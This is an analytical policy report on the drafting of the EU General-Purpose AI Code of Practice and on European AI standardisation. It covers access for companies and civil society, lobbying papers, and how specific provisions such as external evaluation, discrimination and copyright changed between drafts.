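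The AI Office still controlled a good deal. It chose the chairs and participants, set the timetable, wrote the questions for the opening consultation and gave the chairs legal advice. It also wrote the template that providers must use to summarise their training content, even though Article 56 lists these summaries among the subjects for a code, which is voluntary. In the second draft, the AI Office inserted a box suggesting that some of the chairs' thoughts on what counts as a systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines instead.

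The AI Office had planned to appoint a coordinating chair to keep the four groups' work consistent, but it never did. The three groups on systemic risk combined their work into a single safety chapter, while transparency and copyright each had their own. Writing the chapters separately made it easier for xAI to sign only the one on safety.

The chairs could not give the code legal effect. That required companies to sign it and the AI Office and the AI Board to judge it adequate. The co-chair concludes that the text of 10 July must already have reflected the "red lines" of all the main players, because otherwise they could not have completed the signing and approval within three weeks. The co-chair infers this from timing, and companies could also have signed quickly because not signing would have been more trouble. But the co-chair has good reason to stress the drafters' independence, which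 makes this conclusion more credible.

### Provider workshops and working-group meetings

The AI Office held the first provider workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs led the discussion and could ask companies about their answers to the consultation. Companies had therefore already spoken with the drafters before a draft existed, while other groups had only sent in written answers and attended the kick-off. By late March 2025, the Commission had scheduled a fourth round of these workshops.

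The workshops took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send "high-level" minutes to all participants. Even if it had sent them, nobody outside the room could have checked a claim against the record of the company that made it.

Most of what is publicly known about the other participants' experience comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025. The groups interviewed people involved in the process, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. They report that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part but invited only about 30 of them, including 15 US companies, to the provider workshops.

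The other 350 or so organisations met the chairs in large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, though anonymous sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves and had no chat, so most could react only with emojis. People who wanted to speak about a document sometimes had to apply before seeing it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

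| Stage | Model providers | Most other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Consultation, kick-off and a workshop with the chairs | Consultation and kick-off |
| Live discussion of the drafts | Working-group meetings and provider workshops | Working-group meetings |
| Written comments | Open | Open |
| Additional workshops | Already had their own | One for civil society, after the third draft |
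| Text after March 2025 | Some or most reportedly saw it early | No new published draft until the final code |

The investigation has obvious weaknesses. Both groups behind it campaign against corporate influence, and none of their named sources was a chair, an official or a provider. Most of the people who complained about access belonged to organisations that wanted more of it. The Commission had not replied to questions before the groups published. Their conclusion that companies weakened the code also depends on how the drafts changed, which meeting attendance can't show.

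But their description of the meetings is well supported. Hundreds of people attended and could have contradicted it, and the main witness, Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, spoke under her own name. The co-chair, who defends the arrangement, also writes that other participants' live contact with the chairs was limited to four plenary sessions in which few could speak. The claim that the AI Office had not distributed minutes is harder to check because it comes from anonymous sources. It has some support from the European Commission, which wrote on 19 December 2024, eight weeks after the first workshop, that the minutes "will be shared".

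Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since providers made up about 8% of the approved organisations. But participants did not vote, and the chairs could follow one good argument over a hundred weak ones. Headcount would matter mainly if the chairs treated repetition as evidence, or if the number of comments left them too little time for the companies' technical points. The workshops protected companies against the second problem.

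Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements, which describe the provider workshops as additional to the meetings open to everyone.

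The workshops have better defences. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require. The co-chair cites developers' expertise and the fact that only providers can sign the code. Other participants could also ask the chairs for individual meetings.

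These are good reasons for the chairs to spend extra time with developers, but weaker reasons to meet them in private. Trade secrets do not explain the privacy of the workshops, because each company's competitors also attended. A company would have kept its secrets for an individual meeting, so the AI Office could probably have admitted a few academics and campaigners to the workshops without losing much information. Rivals could challenge each other's claims, but they had less reason to when a claim would save all of them money.

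### The consultants

The AI Office hired a consortium to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Intellera had belonged to Accenture since April 2024. Accenture describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta.

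How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. In its call, the European AI Office described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, but gave "consolidating inputs" as an example. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments would have given the consortium some influence, because the chairs were unpaid and had only a few weeks to deal with hundreds of submissions. An objection left out of a summary might never have reached them.

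There is no public evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. Their interest was also indirect, since a firm that installs Copilot does not obviously lose business if Microsoft has to test its models more carefully. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. He wanted to know whether the firms had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone refused to say what it had done for the AI Office, and the other two firms did not answer the groups' questions.

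In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They argued that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. The Commission's own tender terms excluded conflicting interests that might harm the work, and in a 2020 case the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. A more direct test would be to compare the consultants' summaries with the original submissions. If the summaries kept industry's points more often than other people's, the consultants' commercial ties would look much more serious.

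### The last four months

The most serious allegations about access concern the period after written comments closed on 30 March 2025. In late April, the Commission confirmed that the US government's mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the code. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a non-profit that wants stronger enforcement of the Act.

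A cross-party group of MEPs made a similar complaint about a week later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that they had learned of late changes, including the removal of provisions on public transparency. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the MEPs asked the Commission how it could have followed due process when it had not consulted Parliament on these changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text". The lack of consultation was a change, because the chairs had met MEPs during each earlier drafting round.

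This evidence is suggestive but weak. Nemitz and Oueslati cite no document or witness for the early access, and the MEPs qualified their claim with "reportedly". The two accounts differ, since one refers to a small number of US companies and the other to most providers. Regnier denied favouritism in April, before either allegation was made, so he was not responding to them.

The AI Office planned workshops for everyone else on 2 and 3 July to present the final code, according to *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* by CAIDP, a campaign group that took part in the process. CAIDP complained that participants had not seen the copyright provisions beforehand. All three drafts contained copyright provisions, so the complaint must be about the final wording. A presentation eight days before publication left little time to change anything.

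An early look at the text is more useful than an extra meeting in October. A company that sees the near-final wording can focus on the few sentences it cares about most and say whether it will sign if they change. Everyone else is still arguing about a draft that may be out of date. The Commission understandably consulted companies at this point because it needed to know whether they would sign, but it could have sent the same text to all the approved organisations on the same day.

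### Did independent chairs make up for unequal access?

Having neutral experts write a rule removes the bias towards leniency that arises when developers write it themselves, but the experts still lack facts that only developers have. The chairs could work out some of these facts, such as whether a type of test is possible in principle, but not others, such as what the test would cost a particular company. The AI Office could not demand documents or inspect models on their behalf, because its powers to do so did not start until August 2026.

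The chairs seem to have used their independence. They adopted rules that many participants opposed and kept external evaluation despite objections from developers. In March 2025 they also announced plans for separate workshops with civil society and with companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This correction was sensible but late. Van der Geest said the chairs' side told civil society at its workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

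More access would not have guaranteed more influence. Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act met regularly with the chairs but still had to protest in March, in a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), after the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights voluntary. Unlike the MEPs, developers could threaten not to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Independent chairs cannot remove that pressure, and may even feel it strongly, because they have worked unpaid for months on a text that needs signatures.

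According to Andrews, industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to companies. Both sides would probably have complained about almost any text, so their complaints don't show that the chairs struck a fair balance. The reaction of Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who negotiated the AI Act, is more informative. He signed the protest about the late changes, and also said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright while providers had "obtained important concessions". According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, he and his colleague Michael McNamara praised the final balance between industry and civil society. Benifei also wanted companies to sign the code, which gave him a reason to praise it.

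The chairs probably produced a stricter code than the companies would have written for themselves, and the disinformation code's weak start is some evidence for this. They were a good safeguard against one-sided drafting but did little to prevent one-sided bargaining at the end. The secrecy makes it hard to say more, because if a provision changed between March and July, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer supplied a good technical argument, the Commission intervened or the chairs changed their minds. The co-chair also counts unclear accountability among the main problems of the process, because no single group controlled the drafting, signing and approval.

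### The later code on AI-generated content

The AI Office chose essentially the same method for its next code under the Act, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. This implies that it again selected independent experts to lead the drafting and gave them several rounds of feedback. It apparently considered the method a success, even though the first code was more than two months late.

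Access may have been more equal this time. In May 2026 the AI Office held working-group meetings and workshops before the third and final draft, which it expected in early June, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act*. Developers, other technology companies, civil society groups and academics took part. If they attended the same workshops, civil society groups and academics could hear developers' technical claims and answer them before the text was final. But the AI Office may have held separate sessions for each group, as it did for the first code.

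Developers' knowledge probably gave them less of an advantage in the second code. Outsiders can test for themselves whether an image's label survives cropping. The second code also concerns organisations that publish AI-generated content, so developers were not the only people with practical experience of the duties.

According to the European Commission, the developers that signed the first code have set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, so no independent expert leads its discussions.

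## Which provisions of the EU code changed, and did developers' expertise change them?

Three of the six provisions traced here were weakened: the duty to assess discrimination, the protection of whistleblowers and the copyright checks on third-party data. External evaluation stayed in the code despite repeated opposition from developers. A required share of engineering hours and a six-monthly self-assessment appeared in the second draft but not in the final code. Google and Microsoft asked for most of these changes, relying mainly on arguments about law and workload. An official could mostly judge those arguments without inside knowledge of a frontier developer, so private expertise probably explains only a small part of the weakening.

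### Six provisions in four texts

| Provision | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Outside assessment, with "non-restrictive" access to the model | Outside assessment before and after release | Required before release, with two exceptions |
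| Share of engineering hours for risk assessment | None | A specific percentage | Apparently dropped | None |
| Adequacy assessments | "Annual assessment" of the company's safety framework | Every six months | Also an assessment of each model, four weeks after the company notifies the AI Office | Of the framework, at least every 12 months |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the compulsory list of systemic risks | On the compulsory list | On the optional list | Not on the compulsory list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
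| Whistleblowers | A measure titled "Whistleblowing protections" | A commitment with the same title | A promise not to retaliate | Examples within a measure on risk culture |
| Copyright checks on third-party data | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Checks on private and public datasets | Reasonable efforts to learn how others collected the data | None |

Whether the final code looks weakened depends on which draft it is compared with. It looks like a long series of concessions next to the second draft, but it is about as strict as the first on adequacy assessments and engineering hours, and more specific on external evaluation. The chairs added several demanding details in December and later removed some of them.

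In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues described the text as a work in progress and its key performance indicators (KPIs), the detailed criteria for each measure, as preliminary. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no KPIs. A KPI that a company had objected to could therefore have disappeared because the chairs dropped all of them.

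In the opening statement of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs credited the experience of working-group members, among other sources. In the second draft, five weeks later, they added "industry best practice" and "the expertise and experience of providers". Yet the second draft was stricter on engineering hours, adequacy assessments and third-party data. This is slight evidence that the chairs were learning from developers at that stage while still tightening the text, although they might have tightened it further without developers' input.

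### The papers in the German lobby register

Germany requires lobbyists to register the main position papers they send to its government and parliament. As a result, several papers that companies wrote for officials about the code are now public, including one marked "confidential".

Google Germany's register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), confirms that Google filed the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* and sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The paper presents the "shared feedback" of several model providers but does not name them, so the other companies behind it are unknown.

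According to Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft sent the economics ministry two papers of its own: *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, nine days after the deadline for written comments to the chairs. National ministries were worth persuading because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to judge whether the code was adequate.

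The companies make four types of argument. They rely mainly on private knowledge when they claim that a measure is technically unworkable or that it would endanger security or trade secrets. Any competent lawyer could argue that a measure goes beyond the AI Act. Claims about cost fall in between, because only the company knows the exact figure but outsiders can estimate it.

| Request | Who made it | Main argument | Result in the final code |
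|---|---|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Joint paper, Microsoft | Legal scope | Refused, with exceptions |
| Restrict how outside evaluators reach the model | Joint paper, Microsoft | Security and trade secrets | Partly granted |
| Drop the percentage of engineering hours | Microsoft | Technical: it would lock in current methods | Granted |
| End six-monthly adequacy assessments | Joint paper, Microsoft | Cost | Granted; now yearly |
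| Re-run evaluations only after material changes | Joint paper | Cost | Mostly refused |
| Remove discrimination from the compulsory list | Joint paper | Legal scope, and difficulty of measurement | Granted |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory list | Microsoft | Legal scope, and difficulty of measurement | Refused |
| Remove copyright checks on third-party data | Joint paper, Microsoft | Legal scope | Granted |

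The table includes only the requests closest to the six provisions. The joint paper alone contains dozens more, so the table's grants and refusals don't give an overall success rate. But the table shows that the companies got what they asked for on several points where their main argument was not technical.

The three papers also contain very little private information. The companies explained much of what they wanted but revealed little about their models. They objected repeatedly to cost but did not give the price of a single test or say how many staff hours an assessment would take. They called some measures infeasible without describing a failed attempt to carry them out.

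The companies may have told the chairs more, in provider workshops or in longer submissions. On 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft were due, Google sent the economics ministry a 102-page document. A short paper for a ministry is also a poor place for engineering detail, since few of its readers could use it.

### How external evaluation survived

The companies had a reasonable, mainly legal case against compulsory external evaluation. Recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers test their models internally or through independent outsiders, as appropriate. In its April paper, Microsoft concluded that the code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it. It added that few outside experts were qualified to do it and that the science of evaluation was immature.

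The joint paper would have encouraged external assessment only if the company lacked the expertise to do the work itself and could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market. Under this rule, the best-staffed developers would rarely have needed an outside assessor.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wanted the opposite of what Google and Microsoft asked for. In its one-sentence register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), it called for mandatory testing by qualified independent third parties. The final code is much closer to the institute's request than to the companies'.

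The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed and on the market, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Both exceptions resemble conditions in the company papers, and the second could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. But the idea behind the first exception was already in the code's initial draft, where the chairs saw "less need for more comprehensive measures" if a new model had the same capabilities as models that companies had already deployed safely.

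The companies used stronger language about access. The second draft required them to let outside evaluators inspect some or all of a model's internal workings (grey-box and white-box access). The joint paper called this a "red line" because of the risk to security and intellectual property. Its signatories wanted to limit evaluators to an application programming interface (API) for sending the model prompts and reading its answers.

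This is the clearest case of an argument from private knowledge, because the danger depends on how each company stores and protects its models. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, had already said that the draft contained measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models", a claim an outsider would have found hard to refute.

But the joint paper also asked the chairs to delete two security measures, one on protecting stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and one on controlling access to them. The companies said existing law already covered this, and they may have objected only to detailed instructions. Even so, the chairs had some reason to discount the companies' warning about theft, because the companies wanted fewer rules against it.

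The final code kept duties to protect model weights. For testing after release, it requires companies to give outside evaluators free access but accepts an API as one way to provide it. It also forbids retaliation against evaluators who publish in good faith, whereas the joint paper had proposed denying assessors the right to disclose results. The companies therefore lost on outside testing and on whether results could be made public, but won a partial concession on the means of access, which they had called a red line.

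An outside observer can't tell from that pattern whether the chairs found the security argument partly right or worked out which demand could lose them signatures.

### One argument with two results

The first draft listed six risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk had to assess, including "large-scale illegal discrimination". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the chairs to broaden this entry by deleting "large-scale", since harm to a small minority might not qualify, and "illegal", since it is unclear how discrimination law applies to AI models. Google's joint paper proposed removing the entry.

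The chairs moved it to an optional list in the third draft. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The compulsory list also no longer included the use of models to automate AI research, which neither the joint paper nor Microsoft's papers mention.

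The legal dispute was over whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk, which Article 3 of the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The companies had a case that it does not, because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. They also argued that discrimination is hard to measure in the model itself because it depends on how a customer uses the model, for example to screen job applicants.

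CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that under the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A bias in a model that thousands of other products rely on could affect far more people than the same bias in a single product. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. Seven members of the European Parliament took CDT's side. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all seven had worked on the Act as lead or shadow negotiators. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* called the chairs' reading "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

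Developers' private knowledge had little to do with these changes. The claim about measurement is technical, but academics regularly test released models for bias and could have told the chairs how reliable such tests are.

It is also unclear whether the companies came up with the idea. The joint paper attributes it to the chairs, who had asked an open question about it in the feedback form for the second draft. The chairs might have had their own doubts, or a company might have raised the point in an earlier meeting. Either way, the chairs were considering the change before Google sent the ministry its paper.

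In its April paper, Microsoft used the same argument about harmful manipulation, asking the chairs to take it off the compulsory list because it too was "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". The passage shares 27 consecutive words with the one on discrimination in the paper Google had filed six weeks earlier. This time the request failed, and harmful manipulation is still on the list.

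If the argument had been decisive, it should have worked for both discrimination and manipulation. The chairs may have thought that manipulation, unlike discrimination, becomes much more dangerous as models become more capable. They had also just received angry letters about discrimination, so deleting manipulation too would have been harder to defend. Microsoft added that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems, but the request still failed.

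The joint paper and Microsoft's February paper also have almost the same paragraph on technical documentation. Microsoft may have been one of the unnamed companies behind the joint paper, or both papers may have used a trade association's text. Such coordination is legal and common, but it means the chairs should not have counted the two papers as independent opinions.

The final code partly reversed the change. Companies must now look beyond the four listed risks and consider, among other things, risks to fundamental rights. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised this "open-ended risk identification" as a tightened obligation. The requirement is weaker than listing discrimination as a compulsory risk, because each company decides whether discrimination by its model amounts to a systemic risk. But industry groups did not get everything they wanted in the last four months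 of drafting.

### Copyright, whistleblowers and engineering hours

The copyright checks are the clearest loss for the other side. The first draft required companies to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for someone else's dataset. The second draft extended the checks to public datasets. By then, BSA (2024), a software trade association, had asked the AI Office to limit copyright duties to training data under the providers' control. The joint paper and Microsoft's February paper called for the measure to be removed.

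They objected mainly that it reversed the burden of proof, by making developers show that they had complied with copyright law instead of having rightsholders show that developers had not. The joint paper also raised the practical problem that the publisher of a free dataset may offer no way to ask how it collected the material. This is probably true of many datasets, and an official could have confirmed it in an afternoon by trying to contact a few publishers.

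The third draft weakened the duty, requiring only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that gathered the data had respected website owners' opt-outs. The final code covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. A developer that obtains data from a firm that ignored the opt-outs must still obey copyright law, but the code no longer requires it to check how the data was gathered. The chairs deleted the remaining requirement after March 2025, when they had stopped publishing drafts, so there is no public explanation for the deletion.

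Whistleblower protection weakened, although neither the joint paper nor Microsoft's two papers mention it. The protection began as a separate measure, shrank to a promise not to retaliate, and ended as a few examples of what a healthy risk culture might include. The chairs may have thought it redundant, since Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies may also have objected in meetings. Looking only at requests that were followed by a change would miss cases like this, where a provision weakened without any request on record.

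Microsoft objected that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating tests. This is a good technical judgement, because a company that finds a way to test twice as much in half the time should not have to invent work for its engineers. The percentage would also have been easy to manipulate by relabelling ordinary engineering as risk assessment, and only the company would have known. Since the first draft, the chairs had made it a rule to avoid using proxy measures unnecessarily, so they had their own reason to drop the percentage.

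The code's drafters had tried other ways to make companies invest in safety. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a commitment to "roughly matching the elicitation efforts spent on their leading non-safety research projects" for the most severe risks. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do. CSIS thought responsible companies should find this commitment obvious, but called a related suggestion about hiring additional staff "laudable but very intrusive". The final code requires adequate staff, time and engineering support for evaluators, but sets no number.

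The companies argued that reporting adequacy assessments every six months would divert safety researchers into paperwork. The joint paper proposed removing the whole commitment or, if it stayed, making the cycle yearly. The final code requires a yearly assessment, or an earlier one if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate. This suits the companies better than the second draft did, but it roughly restores the first draft's terms. Companies must still update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, although the joint paper proposed tying updates to material changes.

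Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the draft's most intensive requirements. One former insider's opinion is not conclusive, particularly for smaller companies. But it suggests that when the final code dropped a requirement from the second draft, the reason was often something other than infeasibility.

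### Other explanations for the changes

A change that follows a request is poor evidence that the request caused it. Otherwise, the Future of Life Institute's single sentence on mandatory testing would count as more influential than the combined efforts of Google and Microsoft. A better explanation is that independent testing had been in the text since the first draft and the chairs wanted to keep it.

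The first draft is an imperfect record of what the chairs would have written alone, because companies had already met them at a provider workshop on 23 October 2024. On the same day, Google sent the German economics ministry an 11-page paper on the code. The chairs may have dropped some requirements before the draft became public.

Several other pressures coincided with the companies' requests. Between the second and third drafts, Donald Trump took office, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. In the same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Microsoft's first paper also dates from that week. Timing alone cannot establish which of these events affected the third draft.

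The chairs asked about removing discrimination from the code in a feedback form due back on 15 January, five days before Trump took office. US government pressure is therefore unlikely to have been the origin of the idea, though it may have made the change more attractive. Such pressure more likely explains changes made after March, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. However, the checks on datasets were removed while compulsory testing of American models by outsiders was kept, and it is hard to see why the US government would have cared much more about the checks.

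The Commission's turn towards deregulation could explain the general direction of the changes, including the demand for a shorter and simpler text. In late May 2025, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met an official from the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to Euronews (2025), they asked for a code that was "as simple as possible". The Commission already wanted a simpler code, so the companies may have contributed only suggestions about which provisions to cut.

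Legal objections are a stronger rival explanation for the changes to the discrimination and copyright provisions, because a code that exceeded the Act would have been vulnerable to challenge. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the companies lost on compulsory external evaluation even though their legal argument there was at least as good. A recital directly mentions internal testing as an option.

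A threat not to sign could affect any provision. In May 2025, EuroISPA, the European association of internet service providers, and other industry groups warned that an unchanged code would "deter participation" (EuroISPA, 2025). The warning covered mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessment, reporting requirements and some of the copyright measures. The final code kept the third-party involvement, reduced the reporting requirements and dropped part of the copyright measures the groups had warned about. If the threat worked, it worked only on some provisions, perhaps because the chairs believed that companies would tolerate outside testing but not open-ended liability over their training data.

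Nemitz and Oueslati saw these pressures as connected, with US companies exploiting the Commission's wish to make Europe a leader in AI. That is plausible, and it means expertise, bargaining power and politics may have combined to produce the changes, so it could be a mistake to look for a single cause of each one.

### Did existing practice set the ceiling?

Companies can shape a rule without asking for anything if the drafters treat what companies already do as the most they can require. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the code could end up merely legitimising existing practices.

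Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) supplied the most relevant evidence in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure in the safety section of the code's third draft, they searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and reports on new models, for matching passages. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

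This fits the idea of a ceiling, but it also fits a more favourable interpretation. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a code that ignored the best existing practice would not have met that requirement. Even if five companies already follow a practice, others may not. The code raises the standard for those others and makes it harder for the five to weaken their practice unnoticed.

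The mapping is also limited evidence of what companies do. A relevant passage may be much weaker than the measure it is matched to, and staff may not follow a published policy. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess whether any company would comply with the code.

Existing company practice seems most likely to have limited the code in its list of risks. Company frameworks of the time concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and models acting outside human control, and gave little attention to discrimination. The compulsory list ended up with a similar focus. The chairs defended their approach partly by pointing out that "many companies are already using" such frameworks. Campaigners rejected that reason in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They had a point, because what companies already assess is good evidence of what is feasible,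 but not of which risks matter most to the public.

Existing practice was an important guide for the chairs, but other provisions went beyond it. Microsoft complained in February that the second draft's rules on evaluator access went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies chose a few assessors and imposed strict conditions. The final code softened the rules on how companies provide access, but still committed them to providing it, when previously they could withdraw it. Harmful manipulation is an even better example. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its safety framework in April 2025, but the chairs kept manipulation on the compulsory list three months later. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September.

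### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list of full signatories was down to 21 by September 2026.

Google signed the code but still had objections. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, it conceded that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The joint paper had raised much the same objections. Either Google had won less than its critics feared, or it saw no benefit in sounding satisfied while the AI Office was deciding how to apply the code.

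Meta's refusal to sign the code made developers' threats not to sign more credible in any future revision. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the code an "over-reach" that would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", according to *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*. He said that 45 European companies shared this concern. Meta refused even though the final code had already dropped the third-party data checks, the six-monthly adequacy assessments and the compulsory entry on discrimination.

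xAI's decision is harder to reconcile with the industry's lobbying. It accepted the safety chapter, which contains the compulsory external evaluation that Google and Microsoft had opposed for months. It rejected the copyright chapter, even though the chairs had removed the checks on third-party data.

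## Who writes the European technical standards for AI?

Volunteer experts write the standards, on a committee run by two private organisations. Companies and consultancies employ many of these experts, but the two organisations do not publish a membership list, so outsiders can only estimate how many. The committee mainly covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. Private knowledge of a frontier model therefore helps a company less here than it did with the EU code, and time, money and experience of standards procedure matter more.

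### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU legislators have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It revised the request in 2025, after the Act had passed.
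2. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC created in 2021, assigns each standard to one of its five working groups. The experts in the group speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country, and work on the text until they reach consensus. Consensus means that nobody sustains a serious objection, so it does not require unanimity.
3. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, put the draft out for public comment and vote on it. Each one settles its position in a national "mirror committee".
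4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance applies from then on.

Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office, observe JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write them or vote.

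In October 2025, with the work badly late, CEN and CENELEC took two shortcuts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of "already-active experts" who would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented. The boards also let a standard skip the formal vote if the earlier vote had been positive, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. Some experts objected. The shortcuts probably saved months, but they gave more of the drafting to people who had already had time to take part.

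### What about general-purpose models?

The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the EU code until a harmonised standard for them exists, and there appears to be no public timetable for one. JTC 21 could not easily have started work on one early, because in September 2025 its parent bodies postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public comment.

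International bodies have gone further. According to ETUC, by November 2025 the joint AI committee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC was working on guidance about the risks of generative AI, on methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and on ways to assess systems that generate text. European committees often adapt ISO texts, so developers who want to influence a future European standard may do best to start at ISO.

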